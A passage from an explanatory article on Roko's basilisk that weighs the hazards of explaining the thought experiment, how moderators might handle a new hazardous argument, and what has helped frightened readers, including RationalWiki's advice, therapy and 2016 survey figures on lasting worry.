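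Explaining the basilisk also has drawbacks. Every account introduces it to somebody, and a few of those people will worry about it. Explaining it may also make people take other ideas about AI less seriously. The Alignment Forum cites Peter Hurford's argument that people who promote too many strange ideas at once lose their audience, and Ozy Frantz's reply that looking strange can attract people who are open to new ideas.

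Explaining an argument this famous is the best of the three options. A writer who leaves the basilisk out will now keep hardly anyone from hearing of it, but a reader who meets it without the objections may be frightened for no good reason. The way a writer presents the argument can also stir up harmful states of mind, a risk Bostrom called an evocation hazard. Writers can explain the basilisk without using fear to attract readers, as IFLScience did with a headline calling it a "banned" thought experiment that "you might regret reading about".

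A new argument of this kind would be a different case. Someone who thought they had found one could first show it privately to a few people able to judge it, as Roko could have done. If someone had already posted it, a moderator could remove it quietly, explain the decision to the writer, and make sure readers who had seen it could still get an answer.

### What has helped frightened readers

The evidence about what helps people distressed by the idea is mostly anecdotal. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article because distressed readers kept asking them for help, and they added a section for worried readers. The editor who started the article later said he had received no more emails asking for help. The article may have calmed people, or they may have had less need to write to him once it was available.

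The section gives the objections to the argument and says that other people have worked through the same fear and recovered. It also reminds readers that they don't have to live by a decision theory that gives them terrible results, and suggests spending time with sensible people who aren't interested in LessWrong and talking to them about other things.

The editors also distinguish people who think the argument might be right from those who know it is rubbish but are anxious anyway. Objections can help the first group but are less likely to help the second, who already agree with them. The editors tell the second group that therapists know how to treat anxieties that people recognise as unreasonable, and that university therapists have probably seen patients whose distress began with philosophy or an excessive fear of doing wrong. They admit that no therapy works especially well for existential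 depression, but think talking to a professional can still help.

The worry seems to pass for most people. In the 2016 survey, 142 people said they had at some time felt anxious about the basilisk, not counting those who said they worried about everything, while 29 said they were worried about it when they took the survey. Someone whose worry doesn't pass, or who can't sleep or work because of it, has good reason to see a doctor or therapist, and doesn't need to decide first whether the argument is right.
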